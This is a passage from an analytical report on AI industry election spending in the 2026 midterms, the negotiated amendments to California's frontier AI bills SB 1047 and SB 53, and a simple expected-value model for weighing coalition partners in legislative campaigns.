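| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Democrat |
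| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Democrat |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Republican |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her in November | Democrat |
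| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Democrat |

Groups linked to Leading the Future supplied the South Carolina money, which Stan puts at $4.8 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline". Both sides of the industry's argument had losses, however. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had backed Marques in Alabama. In North Carolina, Leading the Future supported Buckhout and the Guardrails Alliance opposed her.

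Analysts disagree about how much AI itself had to do with the results. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much people dislike data centres and fear for their jobs, which would also explain why the networks became so cautious after the primaries. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

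Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade association Chamber of Progress, doubted in June that AI was a high priority for voters. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. This is consistent with local opposition to data centres, since a voter can reject one near home and still choose a senator based on the cost of living.

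### Money in a Democratic year

These results don't show how many votes the money won or lost. Democrats did very well across the country in 2026, and AI groups had mostly backed Republicans in the competitive races. Democrats won eight of the nine races above. In eight of the nine, AI money was on only one side, and that side won two. The spending may have had no effect, driven voters away, or helped a little, with the candidates otherwise losing by more.

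High success rates are also poor evidence that the spending works. A Fairshake spokesman told a newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by difficulty and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Fairshake therefore backed 84 winners in those 92 races, when it could have expected about 83 if its money had made no difference and the competitive races were coin tosses.

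White explains the many payments to near-certain winners as a way to reward loyalty and improve the groups' win records. A donor might also want access to members who will sit on important committees for years, whether or not they needed help to win. If groups give for either reason, their win rate is a poor measure of their influence over voters.

Brown's two elections, in both of which Fairshake opposed him, show the same difficulty. He lost in 2024, when Republicans did well, and won in 2026, when Democrats did. A reader who looked at only one of these results would probably conclude that Fairshake's money was decisive in 2024 or wasted in 2026.

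### Whether the spending frightened legislators

A group can lose elections and still influence legislation if it makes legislators cautious. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that these groups are partly sending a signal to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future warns them not to push AI rules without consulting the industry, while Public First promises to support those who do. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that Brown's victory gives them less reason to fear it.

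There is little direct evidence that fear of AI money has changed a legislator's vote or stopped anyone from sponsoring an AI bill. Bores warned before the primary that the spending would deter others, but he was a candidate under attack. Even the better-established cryptocurrency lobby has a mixed record. The American Prospect reports that the lobby failed to win enough Senate support for its most important bill despite record election spending.

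Changes in roll calls can easily be mistaken for responses to the threat of election spending. Opposition to SB 53 in California's Senate grew between the two floor votes of 2025, and Leading the Future began a month before the second. But election money isn't needed to explain that growth, because the bill had become stricter by the second vote, and opposition to SB 1047 had grown by just as many senators in the summer of 2024, a year before Leading the Future existed.

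Some legislators weren't deterred. Lasher kept his position on AI after watching the attacks on Bores. In Utah, the White House had pressed Republican state representative Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against AI super PACs and wealthy technology donors, won his race for the state Senate in June, and said he would continue his work on AI. Axios concluded from that week's primaries that challenging the industry was not politically toxic.

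Examples like these are weaker evidence than they seem, because the legislators who defy a threat are the ones who talk about it. A legislator who decides not to write a bill casts no vote and issues no statement, and can always say that other work came first. Wide support for earlier AI laws may reassure that legislator that a bill could pass, but not much about what happens to its author afterwards. The groups still have money to spend, and Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million.

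The state sessions of 2027 should provide better evidence if researchers track who sponsors frontier AI bills as well as which bills pass. Researchers could compare legislators who soon face re-election with those who are retiring, since an election threat should affect only the first group. They could also compare states where Meta or Leading the Future has money ready with similar states where neither does. If sponsors become scarcer only where legislators are most exposed to this spending, deterrence would be a likely explanation, even if every bill that reached the floor still passed easily.

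## What California's bills gave up to win AI developers

A campaign that expects an industry to oppose it can try to win over part of that industry. Scott Wiener did this with both of his frontier AI bills, amending SB 1047 in August 2024 and SB 53 in August and September 2025. Developers had asked for many of the changes, though they had no vote on either bill.

### Anthropic's terms

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, about SB 1047. The company did not support the bill as written but promised to support it if the legislature made every change on a detailed list (Anthropic 2024). If the legislature made only some of the changes, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result.

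Anthropic's main complaint was that the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose precautions fell short, even before anyone was harmed. The company thought it was too early for this because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing its safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities.

Anthropic proposed that each developer publish a safety plan of its own design. If a weakness in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that an AI developer differs from a laptop maker, which should not be liable when a terrorist uses its product, because the developer can train a model to refuse destructive requests. It expected honest sceptics to like the proposal, since a company that thought catastrophes unlikely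 could spend little on preventing them, at its own risk.

### The amendments of August 2024

The Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 on 15 August with a long set of amendments. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) dates the new text to 19 August and shows a further round on the 22nd. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, gives the reasons for each change. (Nathan Calvin then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill.)

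| Subject | Old text | New text | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board | Anthropic, and others worried about overhead |
| Yearly certificate | Signed under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance | Anthropic |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | Anthropic had criticised the old standard |
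| Attorney general | Penalties possible without harm | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk | Anthropic |
| Modified models | No permanent spending floor | No duties for anyone who spends under $10 million | Anthropic, and open-source developers |

According to an early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates and issued guidance that developers had to consider. Anthropic feared that an office with a vague mandate and no experience of building such models would make bad rules. The amendments removed the division from the bill but moved three of its tasks to the state's Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, publishing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Anthropic had wanted the agency to do only the first of these, and only to raise the threshold. The bill became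 stricter for auditors, who could have ignored the division's guidance but would have to follow the agency's rules.

An earlier draft on LegiPlex would have required a developer's chief technology officer to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. In the final version, that officer or a more senior one would have signed a statement for the attorney general. Lying to a public agency was already illegal, as Calvin points out, so the change gave up little enforcement. But it took an argument away from opponents. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes their misleading warnings that developers could go to jail when other people misused their products.

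*Reasonable care* means the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and it is the most common standard in lawsuits over accidental harm. Under "reasonable assurance", developers would have come closer to vouching for the outcome. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text sent to the governor, lists four things a court should weigh: the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated risks. Anthropic had asked for such a clause. The comparison with other developers' plans would also have suited Anthropic, since it already had a plan and some of its competitors did not.

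The bill's final text still let the attorney general sue over any violation, even before harm occurred, but a developer would pay a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The maximum penalty for a model that cost $100 million in computing power to train would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also still ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, although California courts require a threat of irreparable injury. These changes to the attorney general's power were smaller than some reports suggested. Crouse (2024), for example, wrote in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that the company had persuaded the state to remove language exposing developers to legal action by the attorney general.

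*Open models* are models that anyone can download and modify. Programmers feared that adapting such a model would make them responsible for it. The new text exempted people who spent less than $10 million on computing power to modify a large model, and no agency could change that figure. Anthropic had proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $300 million, that threshold would have been $30 million, so a company that spent $20 million adapting it would have been exempt under Anthropic's formula but not under the one that passed.

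Wiener turned down some requests. Anthropic wanted 15 days to report a safety incident, but the bill kept its 72-hour deadline. It also kept its protections for contractors who reported dangers and its requirement that large data centres check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Wiener did drop a rule on uniform pricing that was unrelated to catastrophes, and he added a duty to publish safety plans and audit reports, which Anthropic had partly requested.

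### Anthropic and the other companies

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's Dario Amodei placed the new bill halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed (Anthropic 2024). The company now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. This was weaker than the support it had offered in July in return for all its proposed changes.

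The company most valued the requirement that developers publish a safety plan and be honest about it, because nothing yet stopped a developer from misleading the public about its safety tests. It still worried that auditors would have to judge "reasonable care" with little guidance, and that injunctions could lead to overreach. It asked the state to apply the law with restraint.

Amodei also thought the bill drew so much opposition partly because its backers had underrated the problem of needless burdens until very late. If so, the same amendments might have won more support in the spring, before other companies had committed to stopping the bill.

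OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition on the same day. It praised the aim of safe development but argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were a matter of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply is almost fair, since the letter mentions the safety plans and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that federal agencies should do such work.

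No amendment to a California bill could have satisfied that objection. The same is partly true of the objection from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which urged a veto on 22 August, arguing that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts. Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told him on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead, and it still opposed the bill after the amendments.

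Some of Newsom's fellow Democrats in Congress were more open to persuasion, but the amendments did not win them over. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the new text was clearer and more flexible, but they still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

### SB 53 before and after its amendments

Senator Scott Wiener's second bill, SB 53, contained much weaker requirements from the start. His first, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk, and exposed them to damages. SB 53 had none of these provisions. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Wiener's office, stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm caused by AI. The biggest concessions therefore came before anyone had bargained over SB 53's wording.

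The bill then became stricter before it became milder. On 16 July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding yearly independent audits from 2030. It also limited the bill to developers with over $100 million in annual revenue, to spare small companies. The 8 July version contained neither provision and left the size of the penalty blank.

By September the bill had lost much of this. The later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes and describes them as narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns". The dates below come mainly from Transformer, which described the bill between its two rounds of amendment, and the San Francisco Public Press, which covered both rounds.

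| Subject | July | September | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | 29 August |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | 29 August |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | By 5 September |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | Probably 5 September |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | 5 September |
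| City and county rules on frontier models | Allowed | Preempted | By 5 September |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state | By 5 September |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | Over 100 | Over 50 | 5 September |

(*Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model.)

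The audit requirement stayed in the bill for about six weeks. The final bill gave up nothing compared with the version of 8 July, which had no audit requirement, though dropping the audits looks like a large concession compared with the July committee version. The committee said it added them because the governor's working group on frontier AI had recommended outside assessments, but negotiators sometimes add a demand so that they can later trade it away.

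For the smallest companies covered, the penalty fell more as a share of revenue than in dollars, because the revenue threshold rose at about the same time. A $10 million penalty would have equalled 10 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the July committee's rules, while a $1 million penalty equals 0.2 per cent for the smallest company subject to the main duties in the final bill.

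The Public Press divided the new maximum penalty by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life. This is misleading because the penalty applies when a developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework, and is not compensation for deaths. Victims could still sue under ordinary law, and Transformer points out that published frameworks could help courts decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

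The final September bill raised the revenue threshold, but it was stricter than the July committee's version for small companies with very powerful models. The July version placed no duties on a developer with less than $100 million in revenue, however powerful its model. Under the final bill, only companies with over $500 million in revenue must publish a full framework, but every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

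The lower casualty figure also strengthened the bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 came from. His communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the Public Press that they had needed to pick a number.

### Who asked for the SB 53 changes

Readers can compare SB 1047's amendments with Anthropic's letter line by line, but the record for SB 53 is much less detailed. Mebust said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics all took part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet. When the Public Press asked who had wanted which edit, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

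Some changes resemble developers' earlier requests. In 2024 Anthropic asked for contractors to be removed from SB 1047's whistleblower rules, and a year later SB 53 dropped them from its own. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard at least as strict as California's. This is much narrower than Lehane's request, and other people may have had the same idea.

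The advice of the governor's working group explains only some of the late changes. The group recommended judging AI by its *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. An exemption for information that is already public in much the same form fits that advice. But the group had also emphasised independent evaluation, and the amendments removed the audits. They also raised the revenue threshold fivefold, although the group had called such tests of company size "generally undesirable", partly because a small company such as China's DeepSeek could build a powerful model.

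The trade groups didn't publicly ask for the higher threshold of $500 million either. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association quoted the working group's warning back to Wiener and said the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. Somebody may have argued for the higher threshold in private, perhaps on behalf of growing companies.

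The choice of officials is a better sign of the governor's influence. Under the July version, developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor and could also have redefined which companies the law covered. The September version sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and had the Department of Technology recommend changes in coverage for the legislature to decide. Both agencies belong to the governor's administration. A governor's staff would naturally prefer that arrangement, though an emergency office is also a sensible place to send incident reports.

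### Support for the second bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. The company still preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Washington. It welcomed a bill that relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047.

The next table compares both bills with what the company had requested in July 2024.

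| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| No new regulator | Partly met | Met |
| No penalties over the content of a safety plan before harm | Partly met | Met |
| 15 days to report an incident | Refused | Met |
| No contractors in the whistleblower rules | Refused | Met |
| No identity checks on buyers of computing power | Refused | Met |
| Liability for a catastrophe tied to the safety plan | Met | Absent |

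The last row is hard to explain as an attempt to please Anthropic. In its August 2024 letter, the company called stronger incentives essential, because without them a developer could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework requires. Wiener had therefore given up something Anthropic wanted to keep. The loudest attacks on the liability provisions in 2024 came from other companies and investors, and the working group's report, according to Transformer, contained no serious discussion of liability. Either the attacks or the report explains the absence of liability provisions from SB 53 better than Anthropic's endorsement does.

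Most industry groups did not follow Anthropic. The three trade groups would still oppose the bill unless Wiener changed it further. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted the bill to say that a developer was not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. They also objected to sending the state quarterly summaries of internal risks, fearing that hackers or foreign governments would obtain them. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. Google took no public position.

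KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Meta called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation after Newsom had signed it, so the statement could not have affected his decision. A company that fought a law and lost may praise it for many reasons, including a wish to influence the regulations that follow. Meta's statement could still help protect the law, since the company would look inconsistent if it soon campaigned for repeal.

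The concessions may have quieted the opposition without winning it over. In 2024, critics published articles warning that SB 1047 would destroy start-ups. In 2025, Transformer reports, companies mostly complained to Wiener's office instead, about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. The industry's late spending against SB 53 showed that quieter opposition need not be weaker. But a governor may find it easier to sign a bill when its opponents complain about reporting schedules than when they warn that it will destroy start-ups.

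### Whether the support moved anyone with a vote

There is little evidence that the amendments to SB 1047 won votes on the floor. Senate opposition grew after the amendments, but it might have grown more without them, so the roll calls can't show whether the amendments helped.

The concessions more likely mattered at the committee stage. In both years the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from the suspense file with amendments that weakened it. Anthropic had addressed its list to the committee's chair. Perhaps she or the Assembly's leaders insisted on changes before letting SB 1047 through, and found a convenient set in the company's letter. The committee makes these decisions in private, so outsiders can't confirm this. If so, the amendments satisfied a holdout inside the legislature, and winning over Anthropic was a by-product.

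The 2024 concessions did not win over Governor Newsom. None of the August changes addressed his main stated objection, that SB 1047 singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. Wiener could have accepted every change Anthropic requested without meeting that objection, because the company had praised the bill for focusing on large developers and largely sparing small ones.

Some observers doubt that Newsom's stated objection was his real one, and Transformer writes that he gave in to industry pressure. On that view, the concessions failed because they had softened only one company's position. The Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered their opposition, and several of the biggest kept pressing for a veto.

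The second time, Wiener started from a report that Newsom had commissioned, and the governor's office joined the discussions over the text. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". A governor who has helped write a bill has already obtained much of what he could gain by threatening to veto it. Newsom would also have found it awkward to reject a bill presented as the work of his own experts.

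Anthropic's endorsement may also have helped. Newsom did not want to seem hostile to the industry, and the endorsement let him point to a large Californian developer that said the duties were workable. But his office had been involved in the changes before Anthropic endorsed the amended bill. It is at least as plausible that the prospect of his signature made it easier for Anthropic to endorse the bill, since a company gains little by backing one that is about to fail.

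Two cases aren't enough to show how much any of this contributed. Between 2024 and 2025, the bill lost its liability provisions, the governor gained a report and a part in the drafting, and Anthropic moved from a cautious letter to a full endorsement. Congress's failed attempt to stop states from passing AI laws also changed the politics around the bill. These changes happened together, so any of them could explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second. Nobody can know whether he would also have signed SB 53 if it had kept its audits and its $10 million penalty. If he would have, the late concessions weren't needed to get his signature.

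New York isn't an independent third test, because Governor Hochul took much of her proposal from SB 53. A more informative test would be a bill that a governor helped write and every developer opposed, or one that developers endorsed while the governor stayed out of the drafting.

### Amendments that repaired the bills

Some of the amendments to SB 1047 were clearly corrections, and Calvin presents many of them that way, although the discussion above treats the amendments as concessions. The old text required a developer to describe its tests in detail before training began, although training can take months and testers learn as it proceeds. The new text instead required the developer to record its tests before release. A supporter of the bill should have wanted that change even if no company had asked for it.

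The same question is a fair way to sort the other amendments. The reasonable care standard passes fairly easily, because judges have long experience applying it and a developer can't foresee everything a model might do, though a campaigner who wanted the strictest possible duty would disagree. The spending floor for modified models spared researchers who could not have afforded a compliance department. Removing the Frontier Model Division is harder to judge, because it avoided the cost of a new office, but the state may need specialists to understand what developers publish.

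The July text of SB 53 had faults too. It defined a catastrophe partly as over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". Read broadly, that might have included a fall in a company's share price, so the final bill excludes lost share value. The July text would also have made developers report any loss of control over a model that caused even slight property damage, and the office receiving the reports might have missed a serious one among hundreds of trivial ones.

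Removing contractors from the whistleblower rules looks much less like fixing a flaw in the bill. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that protection for contractors could extend to food vendors, but SB 53's July text had already limited it to outside organisations that help a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk. People in those organisations are the most likely to discover a danger, and the committee's staff noted that outside testers and auditors would now have no protection under the bill. The trade groups objected more broadly that existing law protected whistleblowers well enough and AI did not need its own rules.

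The audits would not have begun until 2030, which already addressed the complaint that there were too few qualified auditors. There is still a case for removing them, since legislators may write a better audit requirement after watching how developers behave for a few years. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, described SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules. For now, enforcement depends heavily on employees reporting problems.

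Woodside was less comfortable with the change to incident reports. A thief who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards, so the theft alone is a warning of possible harm. SB 53 as passed does not require the developer to report the theft until it has led to a death or an injury.

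## What one more partner adds and costs

Whether Wiener's concessions to developers were worthwhile depends on how much they raised the chance of a law and how much they lowered its value. A campaign can weigh any potential partner in the same way. Let *p* be the chance that the bill becomes law, and *b* the law's value to the campaign if it does. A new partner changes these to *p*′ and *b*′. If having no law is worth 0, the campaign should admit the partner when *p*′*b*′ is greater than *pb*.

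### The break-even chance

Suppose a bill has an even chance of passing and the law would be worth 10, giving an expected value of 5. A company offers its support if the campaign drops a provision, which would cut the law's value to 8. The campaign should agree only if the company's support would raise the chance of passing above 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. At 60 per cent, the campaign should refuse, even though refusing makes the bill less likely to pass.

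The next table shows how likely the bill must be to pass after a concession for the campaign to break even.

| Chance before | Value cut by 10% | Value cut by 20% | Value cut by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 56% | 62.5% | 83% |
| 80% | 89% | 100% | Impossible |
| 90% | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

If a bill's chance of passing is *p*, giving up more than 1 − *p* of the law's value for extra support is never worthwhile, because the chance cannot rise above 100 per cent. When the chance is 80 per cent, the limit is a fifth, and a campaign that gave up that much would break even only if the new partner guaranteed passage. When the chance is 20 per cent, giving up a fifth is worthwhile for a partner who adds just six percentage points.

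Campaigners can read exactly what a concession removes from the bill, but they have to guess how much the new support helps. If they think the company would add between 5 and 20 points to an even chance, they can't tell whether it would add the 12.5 that the test requires. They may also disagree about *b*. A group that cares most about audits might think dropping them halves the law's value, while a group that mainly wants to protect whistleblowers might hardly mind, so the two can apply the test correctly and reach opposite answers.

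A failed bill can still be worth more than 0, because the campaign may be able to try again. If failure leaves it with prospects worth 3, the original bill is worth 6.5 on average, and the weaker bill needs a better than 70 per cent chance of passing to be worth more. Wiener tried again after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But campaigners who expect a catastrophe or federal preemption before the next session should put a low value on waiting, which lowers the chance the weaker bill needs back towards 62.5 per cent.

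An amendment that repairs a defect can meet the test even if it loses support. If it raises the law's value from 10 to 11, the campaign still gains even if the law's chance of passing falls from 50 to 46 per cent.

### Partners who drive others out

A partner who asks for nothing leaves *b* unchanged, so the campaign should accept the offer if it raises the chance of passing even slightly. Some unconditional endorsements lower that chance, however. Suppose a union already supports a bill that has a 50 per cent chance of passing. A developer offers its support without conditions, which would raise the chance to 65 per cent if nobody else reacted. But the union distrusts the developer and would leave if the campaign accepted, reducing the chance to 45 per cent, so the campaign should decline the offer.

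The campaign might instead look for a change to the bill that would keep both partners. If both stayed and the bill's chance of passing were 65 per cent, the campaign could accept a cut of up to 23 per cent in the law's value. It has to compare whole coalitions, because adding up what each partner would contribute alone would miss the union's departure.

Supporting allies on unrelated issues can also keep other partners away. Grossmann (2025), in *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, discusses research by the political scientist Jesse Crosson, who finds that American interest groups increasingly take positions outside their own fields to unite their side's partisan coalition. This may keep them from forming the broader coalitions they need to pass laws. For example, an AI safety group that endorsed its allies' position on gun control might please them without changing its bill's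 text, but lose a Republican senator whose vote it needed.

### A weak law that spreads

A law's value can include its effects elsewhere. Suppose a concession cuts the law's value from 10 to 6 and raises its chance of passing from 50 to 70 per cent. The expected value falls from 5 to 4.2, so the campaign should refuse. But suppose the weaker law, once in force, would have a 30 per cent chance of inspiring a law in another state worth 5 to the campaign. That adds 1.5 to the weaker law's value and raises the expected value to 5.25, so the campaign should accept.

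However, other states might copy the stronger law too. If they were just as likely to copy it, the original bill would be worth 5.75 on average and would again be the better choice. The prospect of influencing other states favours the concession only if the weaker law is sufficiently more likely to spread. It might be, because a cautious governor may prefer to copy duties that companies already meet in another state. The same reasoning applies to the hope that a weak law will lead to a stronger one at home, since legislators might instead decide that they have dealt with the problem.

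SB 53 gave Governor Hochul a model for weakening the RAISE Act, but also made a veto harder to explain. It helped the New York campaign a lot if she would otherwise have vetoed the act, but hurt it if she would have signed something closer to the original.

### One union at three stages

A bill has to pass several stages, and a partner may help at only one. Suppose a bill has a 50 per cent chance of getting through committee, then 95 per cent on the floor, then 60 per cent of being signed. Its chance of becoming law is the product of the three, or 28.5 per cent. The table compares partners who could each improve one stage.

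| Stage improved | Change at that stage | Chance of a law | Largest cut in value worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 50% to 70% | 39.9% | 29% |
| Floor | 95% to 100% | 30% | 5% |
| Governor | 60% to 80% | 38% | 25% |

A partner who removes all risk of losing the floor vote is worth much less than one who makes a doubtful governor somewhat more likely to sign. A campaign that counts floor votes may overlook this because a governor's intentions are harder to measure.

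Partners can therefore be classified by what they do for the bill.

| Function | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a needed vote or signature | The bill would probably fail without it | A union persuades a committee chair who would have held the bill |
| Insures the margin | The bill could survive more defections | A business group brings three extra votes on the floor |
| Adds nothing | *p* and *b* stay the same | A tenth safety group writes to a legislator who already supports the bill |
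| Costs more than it brings | *p*′*b*′ is less than *pb* | A company wants audits removed in return for a vote the bill doesn't need |

The same organisation can serve several of these functions as a bill advances. In committee, the union brings the chair's support. On the floor, the bill needs 41 votes and has 60, so the union's allies are only needed if other supporters defect. The union's support doesn't help with the governor, who already knows its position and is worried about employers. If the union then insists on a penalty the governor dislikes, that demand could defeat the bill.

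Anything the union won in committee is still in the bill at that point, although the reason for the concession is gone. The campaign might be tempted to remove it to please the governor. Removing it could turn the union into an opponent, and future partners would be less willing to trust the campaign's promises.

### When groups join forces

Research on lobbying coalitions can help campaigners estimate *p*′, but it gives no general answer. In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (2025), Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023. They call the results contradictory on whether coalitions make groups more successful. Some researchers found that groups in coalitions had more influence on policy, and others found that they had less.

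They then looked closely at 16 articles that tested 77 hypotheses about why groups join, 57 of which the data supported. Groups were more likely to join when the issue was prominent and contested, when they favoured cooperation on principle, and when a third party brought them together. Pritoni and colleagues also cite the political scientist Christine Mahoney for the point that a country's political system affects the choice.

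Many researchers have described coalitions as a weapon of the weak, because groups with little money gain most from pooling it. The data supported 11 of the 12 hypotheses that weaker groups join more, but also five of the seven that stronger groups do. Perhaps a group needs some minimum of staff and money before it can join a coalition. These counts are a rough guide, since researchers are more likely to publish hypotheses that the data supported.

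Scholars also define "coalition" in different ways. Some count all the groups on the same side of an issue as a coalition. Most require some coordination, such as sharing information or lobbying jointly, and a few require a formal organisation. A list of a bill's registered supporters shows which groups were on the same side, but not whether they worked together.

*Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, based on a survey of more than 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 US states, found that coalitions tend to have ten groups or fewer. SB 53's list of supporters had 56 entries, so most of the groups on it probably did little together beyond supporting the bill. Three of the entries appear to be names for the same organisation, Encode.

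### Numbers and diversity

A tenth safety group may have little to tell legislators that the first nine didn't, but a union or a company might have something new to add. Researchers have therefore tried to measure a coalition's diversity separately from its size.

One measure is the *effective number* of types, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each type's share. Suppose four safety groups, one union and one parents' group support a bill. The shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the effective number is 2. If four more safety groups join, the coalition grows to ten members but the effective number falls to about 1.5. If one developer joins instead, the coalition has only seven members but the effective number rises to about 2.6.

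The political scientist Geoff Lorenz used interest groups' public statements to compare the size and diversity of the coalitions supporting more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. He reports in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Other things being equal, larger coalitions did worse than smaller ones. Campaign contributions from the groups on each side made no detectable difference.

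Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and prefer bills that can get through the later stages. Support from many kinds of groups suggests that a bill can appeal to many kinds of legislators. His example is the Republican tax cuts of 2017, which passed even though more organisations opposed them than supported them, but the supporters represented a wider range of interests. The example is only suggestive, because the cuts also had unusually strong backing from the party in power.

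Lorenz found that the association between having unlike partners and getting a committee to consider a bill was stronger when one party controlled the presidency and the other controlled at least one chamber of Congress. That will be the case again from January 2027, which would give a campaign for a federal frontier AI bill more reason to seek unlike partners. However, such a bill may have more trouble finding 60 senators than getting a committee to consider it.

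California offers a closer comparison. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, examined 1,914 climate-related Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020. They used the lists of supporters that committee staff publish, and sorted the groups by subject and type of organisation. About 40 per cent of the bills did not get through committee, while only about 3 per cent got through and then failed to get a floor vote or lost it, so a partner who helps in committee helps at the stage where bills most often fail.

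Cohen and colleagues found that bills with more diverse support were more likely to survive, especially when powerful, established groups lobbied little. But they multiplied a measure of diversity by a measure of how many less active groups had written letters. A high score can come from either, so their result cannot show that diversity helps when the number of supporters stays the same. Lorenz's results are better evidence on that point.

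Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions got more of what they wanted than uniform ones on issues that many groups were lobbying about, but less on issues that drew less lobbying. Junk suggests that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure gives diverse partners a reason to overcome their differences.

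If the same pattern holds in California, a mixed coalition would have been more useful for SB 1047, which had 165 registered opponents, than for a bill few people had noticed. This extrapolates from European countries with quite different legislatures.

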